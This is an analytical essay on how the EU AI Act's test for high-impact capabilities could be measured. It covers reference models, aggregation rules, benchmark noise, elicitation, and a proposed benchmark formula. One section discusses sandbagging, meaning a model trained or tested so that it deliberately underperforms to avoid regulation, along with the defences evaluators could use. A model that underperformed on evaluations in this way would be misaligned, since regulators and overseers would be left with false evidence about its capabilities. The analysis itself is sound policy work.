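Developers often restrict access to frontier models. Mantell and Stewart report that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Anthropic restricts some models for much longer. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) describes the current Mythos as the "unguarded" twin of Fable 5.2, which all paying customers can use.

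A model can be on the market without being open to the public. Under the Act, it is enough to supply the model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, so one business customer there could suffice. Restricted models also have recorded test results, such as Claude Mythos Preview's score of 165 on the cybersecurity index. They therefore belong in the reference set. If Mythos and Fable come from the same large pre-training run, the Commission's broad view of what counts as one model would probably cover both. Any capability that testers record in Mythos would then also count as a capability of Fable, even where Fable's safeguards block it.

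Developers have considerable control over this record. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly define what "frontier" means. In one of her examples, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when testing GPT-6 Astra, assuming the model could have done the task. That choice raises the recorded level. In another, Anthropic decided not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, so there was less independent evidence at that point.

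Models that stay inside a laboratory are the hardest case. Article 3(64) compares only with general-purpose AI models, and under the research exclusion in Article 3(63), a model used only for research is not yet one. Publishing its results does not change this, although the word "recorded" seems to suggest it would, because that word determines only which capabilities of the included models count. For example, Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008. The proof is a record of what that model can do, but the model remains excluded from the comparison.

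The Act, which is the binding text, defines high-impact capabilities by reference to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Guidelines shorten this to "the most advanced models". Under the shorter wording, a laboratory model could set the standard, and perhaps a specialised chess program could too.

Excluding unreleased models also makes the test more workable. If they counted and were well ahead of everything on the market, no product would match the most advanced models under a strict comparison, and the capability test would miss every model that people use. A provider could also defend itself by pointing to a competitor's unreleased model that neither it nor the Commission could examine. Epoch AI, for instance, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score.

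The exclusion covers only research, development and prototyping, so a company that runs its accounts or customer service on an unreleased model would have trouble relying on it. It also ends when the company first supplies the model commercially in the EU, even to a single partner. The Act does not make clear whether it still counts as development when a laboratory uses an unreleased model to write most of its code, including code for products already on sale.

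## What it takes to match or exceed them

Once the reference set is settled, a provider still needs to know what its own model must match. Models have many abilities, which rarely improve together. Even on a single ability, two models almost never score the same, and their scores depend on how the testers ran them.

### The every, any and overall rules

The wording allows at least three rules. A model might have to equal the reference on every capability, on any one of them, or on an overall score such as an average. In this invented example, one reference model sets the level to match:

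| Skill | Level to match | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 82 | 92 | 95 |
| Programming | 70 | 71 | 78 | 40 |
| Biology | 75 | 75 | 80 | 45 |
| Law | 75 | 76 | 62 | 50 |
| Average | 75 | 76 | 78 | 57.5 |
| Equal on every skill? | | Yes | No | No |
| Equal overall? | | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal on any skill? | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a model must match or exceed the most advanced models in every capability, only Model A qualifies. Model B also qualifies if the comparison is overall, and Model C joins them if any one capability is enough. Model B has the best average of the three but fails the first test because it is weak at law.

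If the rules use the same tests and the same reference model, the "every" rule is always the strictest, followed by the "average" rule and then the "any" rule. A model that matches or exceeds the reference on every test must also do so on average, and a model that does so on average must do so on at least one test. Adding tests widens the gap between the "every" and "any" rules, since each new test is another chance to fail the first and pass the second.

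The rules also give different results for real models. NIST, the US standards agency, ran several 2025 models on eight benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on only one, a mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%. On Cybench, a hacking test, it lost by 40.0% to 73.5%. With GPT-5 as the reference, Kimi K2 Thinking passes the any rule and fails the other two, with a simple average about 9 points lower. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as the reference, it loses on five of the eight tests, but their averages are only 0.2 points apart.

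When several models set the standard, a rule that requires matching the best recorded score on every test may exclude every model. No model led every test in Artificial Analysis's October index, so even the overall leader would have failed. A definition based on the most advanced models can hardly exclude all of them. A provider could also easily avoid the rule by leaving its model weak at one minor skill.

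The "any" rule has the opposite problem of being too inclusive. It would have put Kimi K2 Thinking in the upper tier because of a 1.3-point lead in mathematics, and it gives the ability to translate poetry the same weight as the ability to design viruses.

The overall rule best fits the interpretation in the European Commission's Guidelines, which refer to a "level of capabilities" above which a model is among the most advanced, a phrase that describes the model as a whole. But an average can hide a dangerous strength. A model that matches the most advanced models in virology but trails them in everything else would fall below the threshold, and would be classified as having systemic risk only if the Commission designated it.

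One compromise would be to require a model to pass in three skills out of four. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) compared rules of this kind on 15 language models, though its aim was to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. A rule that required a pass in all four domains excluded models quickly as the pass mark rose. The paper suggested three out of four as one option, because even the best models have occasional blind spots.

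They also found that the type of average made little difference. A weak skill lowers the harmonic mean more than the ordinary mean, but OpenAI's o1 scored 5.33 on the ordinary mean and 5.19 on the harmonic mean, and GPT-4o scored 3.90 and 3.84. Those models had fairly even abilities. The choice matters more for a model with uneven abilities, such as Model C in the table, whose score would drop from 57.5 to about 51 under the harmonic mean.

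### How close is close enough

A literal reading of "match" leaves no room for near misses. But a benchmark is a sample of all the questions that testers could have asked, so every score is partly luck. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions, has 198 of them. If a model answers 80% correctly, the standard error of its score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 0.028

The standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 5.6 points either way, so the model would probably answer between 74% and 86% of all such questions correctly.

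A one-point gap on this test means that one model answered two more questions correctly on that occasion, which doesn't show that it is better at science. If the two models had answered separate sets of 198 questions, the gap would have to reach about 8 points before luck became an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the models differ on 20 questions, the required gap falls to about 4.4 points. To detect a one-point gap reliably with separate sets, testers would need roughly 12,000 questions for each model.

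A test with few tasks can still show a large difference between models. ExploitBench has 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit software flaws. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of them, while the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20. A model with no successes in 41 attempts probably has a true success rate below about 7%, so luck cannot explain the difference. NIST still gave its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models, because the Kimi K3 estimate was based on this benchmark alone.

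Luck affects the three rules differently. A model exactly as good as the reference at everything would have an even chance of coming out ahead on each test. It would pass the every rule only one time in 16 on four tests, and about one time in 1,000 on ten. A model slightly worse at everything might have a 20% chance of coming out ahead on each test. It would still have an 89% chance of coming out ahead on at least one of ten tests, which is enough to pass the any rule.

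Averages are more stable, because good and bad luck partly cancel. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) ranked 33 models by a weighted score on four benchmarks, then added random noise to the scores. Going by the rank correlation the paper reports, noise of 2.5 points, close to the standard error above, reversed the order of only 9 of the 528 pairs of models, and noise of 5 points reversed 23.

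But the models that swap ranks tend to be adjacent, and a legal threshold always falls between two adjacent models. In the same trial, GPT-4o was the reference and Mistral Large ranked just below it. Four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond would have put Mistral Large above the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs on most of their benchmarks. This reduces the luck in how a model answers each time, but not the luck in which questions the test contains.

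Some results will be too close to call, and a model's classification then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Above 10^25 FLOP, the compute presumption requires providers to show that their models fall short of the frontier, so an unclear result leaves a model in the upper tier. Below the threshold there is no presumption, and the Commission would presumably have to show that a model reaches the frontier, so an unclear result keeps the model out of that tier. Two models with the same scores could therefore end up in different tiers.

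### How elicitation changes a model's rank

A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. It scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 7.1% on GPQA Diamond. NIST measured 87.5% on MMLU-Pro and 72.6% on GPQA for the same model. Those scores would have matched or beaten those of the best model in the trial on both tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues knew that their setup for DeepSeek-R1 was faulty, but a regulator that relied on the lower scores would have missed one of the strongest models of its day.

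Rankings can change even when the setup works as intended. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tested this on four models of 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, using three reasoning benchmarks. The researchers limited each answer to one of seven lengths, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and collected 56,476 answers. They turned off random word choice so that chance variation between runs could not explain the results. On all three benchmarks, the best model changed with the limit, without any change to the models' parameters.

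Those models are small, and 4,096 tokens is a tight limit by current standards. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) evaluates up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The researchers allowed more tokens, let the models condense their earlier work to make room for more, and let them submit answers repeatedly. Larger token budgets raised scores substantially in several fields. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small, fixed budget increasingly understates what frontier models can do. This matters for the legal test because a restrictive setup could make an older model appear to match a newer one.

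The software around a model also affects its scores, especially for agents. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page gives results for some benchmarks both with and without tools. For one programming benchmark, it reports Kimi K3's score in Moonshot's own agent software, but uses the best score from any agent software for most other models. Such differences may help explain why testers disagree. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, while Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first. Under the any rule, the choice of tester could decide whether the model counts as having high-impact capabilities.

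Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that a standard setup is good enough because the legal test depends only on the differences between models, not on the most each can do. The August study weakens this argument because it found that the models' ranking depends on the setup. It is better to compare models across a wide range of budgets, giving each model the same budget at every point, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends for policy decisions.

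Equal test conditions are especially important because Article 3(64) sets the standard as the capabilities "recorded" in the leading models, and developers often record these with large compute budgets and carefully chosen tools. A provider could make its own model appear to fall short by giving it one short attempt at each question. Even with equal budgets, evaluators must still decide how much computation is reasonable. Kimi K3.1 Pro used 150 million tokens to earn the overall score reported on its Artificial Analysis page in October, compared with a median of 87 million. It might have ranked lower if each model had received the median amount.

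### Specialist models

The test applies to a model that is brilliant at mathematics and weak elsewhere, like Model C, only if it is a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission, a model tuned for one task can still be general-purpose if it competently does a wide range of others. A model that can only prove theorems is probably not general-purpose.

If the mathematics model is general enough to count as a general-purpose AI model, only the "any" rule would class it as having high-impact capabilities. That seems the wrong result, because mathematical skill is not among the dangers listed in recital 110. The same scores in biology would be much more worrying. A narrower "any" rule could count only the skills behind the listed harms, such as biology and hacking. This would make more sense as a safety measure, but Article 3(64) does not distinguish between dangerous and harmless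 capabilities.

A video model can count as general-purpose because it can produce a wide range of scenes, although the European Commission excludes models that only sharpen images or fill in missing parts. Suppose a company offers the best video generator in the world. Under the every rule, it would not have high-impact capabilities because it cannot write a contract or fix a program. It would also fall short under the overall rule if most of the tests require written answers. It would qualify under the any rule if making video counts as a capability and the reference set includes other models that do it.

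The overall rule could give a different answer if testers adapted the tests to the model. Burden and colleagues propose testing each model in the medium it was built for, and they count competence in one medium as enough. A video model might then show that it understands cause and effect by generating what happens after a glass falls off a table. But that result would be hard to compare with a language model's score on a written exam. Designation would be more direct, since its criteria treat each modality separately.

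### Models with a skill removed

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company ran an in-house test in which models exploit real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The released version kept more than four-fifths of the other version's improvement over Kimi K3.

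If a model must match the most advanced models in every capability, and hacking is one of those capabilities, Kimi K3.1 Pro falls outside the upper tier, because Moonshot reports that it remains behind the best closed models at hacking. Under this rule, a developer could keep a model that otherwise matched the frontier out of the upper tier by removing one skill. If matching them in any one capability is enough, Kimi K3.1 Pro falls in the upper tier based on Artificial Analysis's results for programming agents, whatever it scores on hacking.

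Under the overall rule, the removal hardly matters. If the hacking test were one of ten equally weighted tests, losing 9.5 points on it would lower the average by less than one point. None of the ten tests in Artificial Analysis's October launch-day score was devoted to hacking. The model scored 55 on that version, fourth among 215 models, so a top-five rule would have covered it. A few days later, Artificial Analysis changed the tests, and the model would no longer have qualified.

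A filter that blocks requests for hacking help leaves the ability in place, and the European Commission does not accept such mitigations as grounds for keeping a model out of the tier. Capability tests should therefore run with the filters off, as they did for the American models in the ExploitBench comparison. Removing the relevant training data, by contrast, makes the model less capable, so its lower score should count. The loss may not be permanent, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train the skill back in, although the law treats changes made by other companies separately.

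### Models that improve after release

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving an earlier release, Kimi K3, much more post-training, the stage that follows the large pre-training run. On the company's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. The Commission would probably count the two as one model. If an update like this brought a model to the frontier, the provider's extra duties would seem to cover the older version too, even though the copies people have already downloaded would be no more capable than before.

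An improved model can come under all three rules, but at different times. One better skill is enough for the "any" rule, while the "overall" rule requires broad progress and the "every" rule requires the model's weakest skill to catch up. Meanwhile, the leading models also improve. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index in early December.

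A model can also appear to improve without being changed, if users find a better way to prompt it or someone connects it to a new tool. The word "recorded" applies only to the reference models, so a candidate only needs to have the capabilities, even if nobody has noticed them. If a new prompt alone reveals frontier performance a year after release, the model arguably had high-impact capabilities from the start, and its provider had duties it did not know about. Fining the provider for that year would be hard to justify if careful testing could not have found the ability. A new tool is a harder case because it may add an ability the model did not have on its own. Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider a model's tools when deciding whether to designate it, but Article 3(64) does not mention them.

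## How benchmarks could measure the test

To compare models overall, a regulator needs a list of tests and a way to combine the results. Article 51(1)(a) calls for "indicators and benchmarks" but names none, and the Commission has not chosen any either. The most detailed proposal is the external study for the Joint Research Centre that used GPT-4o as its reference model. The study combines four test scores into one number, which a provider can calculate with simple arithmetic and compare with GPT-4o's.

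### What the Commission has adopted so far

The European Commission's published text of Article 51, current to 27 July 2026, lists no benchmarks, and the Commission does not appear to have added any since by delegated act. *Companion legislation*, a guide by the Austrian communications regulator RTR that seems to date from 2025, lists ten powers to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act, none of which the Commission had used at that time.

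In February, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) described an internal document that moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down the Commission's list of priorities for 2026. Those criteria include benchmarks. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), this may not rule out adoption within the year, and a review of the compute threshold is among the priorities. By April, the Commission had not committed to updating that threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

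The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July, sets rules for how the Commission will examine models, including access to models, the independence of outside experts and the procedure for fines. Its chapter on evaluations names no benchmark, passing score or reference model. Technical standards will not supply these soon. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies for any standard on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service.

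CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists a call for projects to build example benchmarks that would uncover hidden capabilities in trained models, and to share those benchmarks with providers and policymakers. The AI Office is seeking contractors through a tender called *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. Five of its six lots each cover one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and the contractors would develop evaluation tools that only the Commission can use. These tools would help the Commission judge how dangerous a model is, not whether it matches the most advanced models.

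For now, a company with a strong model below 10^25 FLOP must choose its own tests to find out whether the extra duties apply.

### Turning four scores into one

Hobbhahn and colleagues collected the results of 33 language models on four benchmarks in early 2025:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA Diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
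- MATH level 5 is the hardest of the five levels in a set of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.

For actual use, they would add smaller versions of two agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real software, and MLE-bench, in which it builds machine-learning systems. The trial included neither.

They combine the scores with principal component analysis. Imagine that 33 pupils sit four exams. Pupils who do well in one exam tend to do well in the others, so a single overall mark can capture most of the differences between them. Principal component analysis uses the results themselves to find the weights for that overall mark, and nobody has to decide beforehand how much mathematics should count. It works in three steps:

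1. For each benchmark, subtract the average score of the 33 models from each model's score, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. This puts all four tests on the same scale.
2. Find the four weights that make the weighted sums differ as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise bigger weights would always produce bigger differences.
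3. Apply the same averages, standard deviations and weights to any new model.

The resulting number, called the first principal component, accounted for 69% of the variation in the four sets of scores. It would have accounted for about 25% if the tests had been unrelated. The second and third components, which reflect models doing relatively better on some tests than others, accounted for 18% and 6%. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability, and earlier research found that such components rise with training compute.

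With the scores written as fractions, the three steps reduce to one formula:

Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA Diamond, L on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval.

The four tests count almost equally, with shares of 26%, 25%, 25% and 23% once the scores are on the same scale. GPQA Diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closest together, so each percentage point separates them more. Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model in the trial a score of zero.

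For GPT-4o the formula gives:

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

For Mistral Large, in its version of November 2024, it gives:

2.60 × 0.697 + 3.27 × 0.419 + 2.30 × 0.556 + 1.98 × 0.866 − 5.25 ≈ 0.93

The published scores are slightly higher, at 0.993 and 0.942, because the authors calculated them with unrounded weights. With GPT-4o as the reference, Mistral Large falls just short of having high-impact capabilities. These are some of the results that Hobbhahn and colleagues report:

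| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.792 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 93.9% | 1.779 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 |
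| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 87.8% | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (faulty run) | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 |

The formula is a version of the overall rule, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored lower than GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval but ranks above it because of its higher mathematics score. Mistral Large also beat GPT-4o in mathematics, by 8 points, but not by enough to offset its lower scores on the other three tests.

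Since the weights are nearly equal, a plain average would work almost as well. GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%, and the same nine models score at least as high as GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplified version, in which the authority can also set the weights. This version seems better for a legal test because a company that disputes its result can immediately see where it lost points. The full method is more useful for benchmarks whose scores do not run from 0% to 100%, such as one that measures the length of tasks a model can complete.

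### Screening out weaker models

Running every benchmark on every model would be a waste of money, so the proposal has three stages:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is out.
2. The provider runs GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%.
3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the overall score.

Hobbhahn and colleagues call these percentages illustrative. They do not apply the stages to their own data, but this is easy to do with the published scores. The first stage removes 19 of the 33 models. It is unclear whether the second stage excludes models that miss either cut-off or only those that miss both. If missing one is enough, three more models drop out, including Claude 3 Opus, which passes in science but not in mathematics. That leaves 11 models for the final stage, where Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro fall below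 GPT-4o.

The cut-offs work on this data, since they exclude no model that outscores GPT-4o. But GPT-4o clears the mathematics cut-off by only 2.6 points. A model with the same overall ability but slightly weaker mathematics would be excluded before its overall score was calculated. The screening therefore adds an "every" rule with a lower bar, because a model must meet the cut-off on each of three tests.

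### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues changed the data and ranked the models again to see whether the ranking depended on its details. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points in each score | 0.966 |
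| Random noise of 5 points | 0.913 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.818 or 0.721 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| One model removed (average of 100 trials) | 0.999 |
| 20 models removed (average of 100 trials) | 0.978 |
| 30 models removed (average of 100 trials) | 0.813 |

For noise of 10 points, the paper gives two values of tau, 0.818 and 0.721, without explanation. The higher one is probably right. Tau depends on how many of the 528 pairs of models change order, and 48 swapped pairs give 0.818, while no whole number of swaps gives 0.721 unless some models tie.

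The authors conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. But removing a benchmark changes little because the four benchmarks largely measure the same thing. None of them would be likely to detect a model's unusual talent for biology or hacking, and the ranking would look just as stable. The authors warn that adding programming benchmarks does not help to assess biological abilities.

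### Faulty results

Random noise is also a smaller problem than a faulty test. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66 after running out of tokens. With NIST's results for the model on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and GPT-4o's results in mathematics and programming, the formula would give it about 2.28 and rank it fourth. Under the three-stage screening, its faulty 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended the examination after one test.

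A regulator could have caught this error. GPQA Diamond gives four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%, and 7.1% means the model mostly failed to answer. Other rows look wrong too. QwQ-32B-Preview, another Chinese model, scored 1.5% on GPQA Diamond and 80.5% on HumanEval. Llama 2 7B, a small, old Meta model, scored 8.3% on MMLU-Pro but 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, above o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing scores with estimates, which might explain that result. They present the table as a demonstration with known faults and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

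A prescribed procedure would prevent some of these faults. For the four question-and-answer benchmarks, the proposed procedure would have the model reason step by step, without worked examples and with a fixed amount of randomness in its choice of words. For agents, it would require at least a command line, a way to run Python code and a tool for editing files. It does not specify a token limit for either, even though a token limit ruined the result for DeepSeek-R1.

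### When benchmarks stop separating the best models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. In 2025, they suspected that HumanEval was already saturated for frontier models and that MMLU-Pro was close to it.

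MMLU-Pro has since become less useful for distinguishing between leading models. They were scoring between the high 80s and 90% in May 2026, according to a second-hand report by Tech Jack Solutions. The figure is plausible, since DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, had already scored 87.5% when NIST tested it. HumanEval and MATH level 5 left little room for improvement even in the original trial, where o3-mini scored 97.0% and 95.2% respectively.

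The one-point rule would miss most of this. Models cluster around 90% on MMLU-Pro, which is 10 points below the maximum, so it would stay on the list. HumanEval would have stayed too, because the top three models in the trial were 3 to 6 points below the maximum. GPQA Diamond would come off the list only if each of the top three models got at least 197 of its 198 questions right. This may be impossible because, as the paper acknowledges, some questions may have wrong answers in the key or no answer at all. Under the proposal, the regulator could lower the maximum to allow for such errors, but somebody would first have to find them.

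A better rule would compare the gaps between the leading models' scores with the margin of error. If the gaps are smaller, the benchmark can no longer rank those models, whether they score 90% or 99%.

Saturation also limits how far ahead a model can get on the combined score. A model with 90% on MMLU-Pro and 95% on the other three tests would score 4.26, and a model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90, only 0.64 higher. In the trial, a gap of that size separated GPT-4o from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models.

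How much this matters depends on the reference model. The four benchmarks can still show whether a new model beats GPT-4o, which answered fewer than half of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but they are of little use for showing whether it matches Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The words "most advanced" seem to require a reference model close to the frontier, and the closer it is, the harder the tests have to be.

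The other criteria for choosing benchmarks make harder tests difficult to add. A benchmark should be widely accepted, for example with more than 100 citations, which take time to accumulate. It should be public if providers are to test their own models, but then its questions can leak into training data and inflate the scores. It should also cost no more than about $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days to set up and run, which makes long agent tasks harder to include. The proposed way to reduce the cost is to use fewer tasks, such as 50 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. For a model that solves 70% of them, this widens the 95% margin of error from about 4 percentage points to about 13.

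Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the test procedures every six months with the help of an expert group. This schedule is hard to reconcile with the Act if every revision needs a delegated act. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each delegated act and can extend this period by another three, so a revision could be due for replacement before it took effect.

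### Choosing the reference model

The formula ranks models but cannot determine the cutoff for the most advanced ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that decision to the authority, which would make it on legal, policy and risk grounds. They call their own choice of GPT-4o as the cutoff arbitrary, and by July 2025 they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic.

The choice of reference model changes the result far more than any detail of the statistics. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models qualify. With o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two do. With GPT-4o mini, eleven qualify, including Mistral Large, the best European model in the trial. Whether Mistral Large qualifies therefore depends on which OpenAI model the Commission picks, and the Commission could not calculate which pick is correct.

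The paper says that an updated threshold should fall between the least capable model in the most advanced group and the best model outside it. Applying this rule requires already knowing which models are in the group. The method is useful because it can consistently extend a judgement about a few well-known models to all the others, but the Commission still has to make that judgement and defend it against companies whose models are just above the threshold.

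A company could also dispute the reference on technical grounds, because "GPT-4o" refers to several versions that OpenAI released over time, with different scores. A legal rule would have to name the exact version and either require that it stay available for testing or fix its score permanently.

### Deliberate underperformance

Companies normally want high scores, but a test that brings extra duties gives some of them a reason to want low ones. Researchers call deliberately poor performance on a test sandbagging. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a developer could do this, by training the model to do badly on the tests or by running the tests in a way that holds the model back.

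A small drop in score can move a model near the line below it. Qwen2.5 72B was 0.115 above GPT-4o, and eight more wrong answers on GPQA Diamond would have put it below. That 4-percentage-point loss is within the test's normal margin of error, so the result alone would not look suspicious. The screening makes this even easier, because a single score below a cut-off can end the process.

The authors propose several defences:

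- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose those that do.
- The authority prescribes how to run the tests, which leaves less room for a weak setup.
- The authority can keep some questions secret and compare the results.
- If the authority gets a substantially better result with the method that the provider says it used, the authority's result counts.

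They also rely on reputation, since a company that reports poor scores makes its product look bad to customers, but this doesn't deter a company if the scores go only to the regulator. The deterrent was stronger when developers advertised their MMLU-Pro and HumanEval results. Once a benchmark is saturated, customers give it less attention, and a company can report a poor result there while promoting the model with newer tests.

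The rule about whose result counts also has a gap, because it applies only when both sides use the same method. If the provider follows the prescribed procedure and the Commission gets a much better score with a different prompt, the proposal does not specify which score counts. The better score should count, because Article 51(1)(a) concerns the capabilities a model has.

The European Commission's new powers offer more protection than the proposal does. Under the regulation of July 2026, the Commission can demand the same access that a provider's own employees have, including access to the model's parameters. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so the provider cannot see the evaluators' questions. With the parameters, evaluators can briefly train a model on similar tasks and see whether its score rises sharply, which would suggest the model already had the ability. But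 the Commission can do this for only a few models at a time, and it first needs a reason to examine them.

A developer might also make its model worse at everything to stay out of the upper tier. Hobbhahn and colleagues list this as a form of gaming, but it seems harmless. If the model really is less capable, it does not have high-impact capabilities and the low score is correct.

### Indices that can change their tests

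If the benchmarks are replaced every six months, scores from the old and new lists are not comparable. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 55 points to 46, so a threshold of 50 points would have released its provider from the duties even though the model had not changed.

Epoch AI's capabilities index deals with this by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as it estimates how capable each model is. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

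Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1, models with capabilities of 150, 160, 170 and 180 would be expected to score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Each model is 10 points more capable than the one before, but the difference in scores shrinks from 23 percentage points to 15 and then to 7. The index corrects for this by counting a small gain near the top of a benchmark for more than the same gain in the middle. But when all the leaders score about 98%, luck and faulty questions decide their order, and the index can't reliably rank them without harder tests.

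Models do not all have to take the same tests. If an old model and a newer one took one test, and the newer one and the latest took another, the results place all three on the same scale. This suits a legal standard that has to change over time. The Commission could replace an old benchmark without starting a new scale, and a threshold in points would keep roughly the same meaning until the Commission raised it. The scale also has no upper limit.

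The index would still have weaknesses as the basis for a legal duty. A model's score can change when new results come in for other models, because those results change the tests' estimated difficulty. The results also come from testers who use different setups, which is a serious problem if some setups hold a model back. And the index describes a model with one number, so it is no better than the JRC formula at revealing a single dangerous skill. The Commission could apply the method only to results from its own standard procedure.

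Burden and colleagues take another approach in their study of general-purpose models, using a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels. It rates test questions by how much they demand of particular abilities, such as logical reasoning or searching for relevant details. A model's score then reflects the level of difficulty it can handle. This would also help here because each ability gets a separate score. The Commission could see that a model matched the leaders in reasoning but trailed them in language, and a company could see which abilities it would be held responsible for.

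### Adding tests for dangerous behaviour

All these measures rank models by ability, and a high rank does not show that a model is dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that would also consider models' results on safety benchmarks, which test for harmful outputs and behaviour. Vanschoren co-wrote the capability study with two others, and presents the two papers as complementary.

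The argument is that a model can trail the frontier in general and still be good at helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Capability scores would miss it, while a test designed for that danger might not. Testing would take place in two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes inexpensive capability tests, plus quick checks for manipulation and for signs that people could lose control of it.
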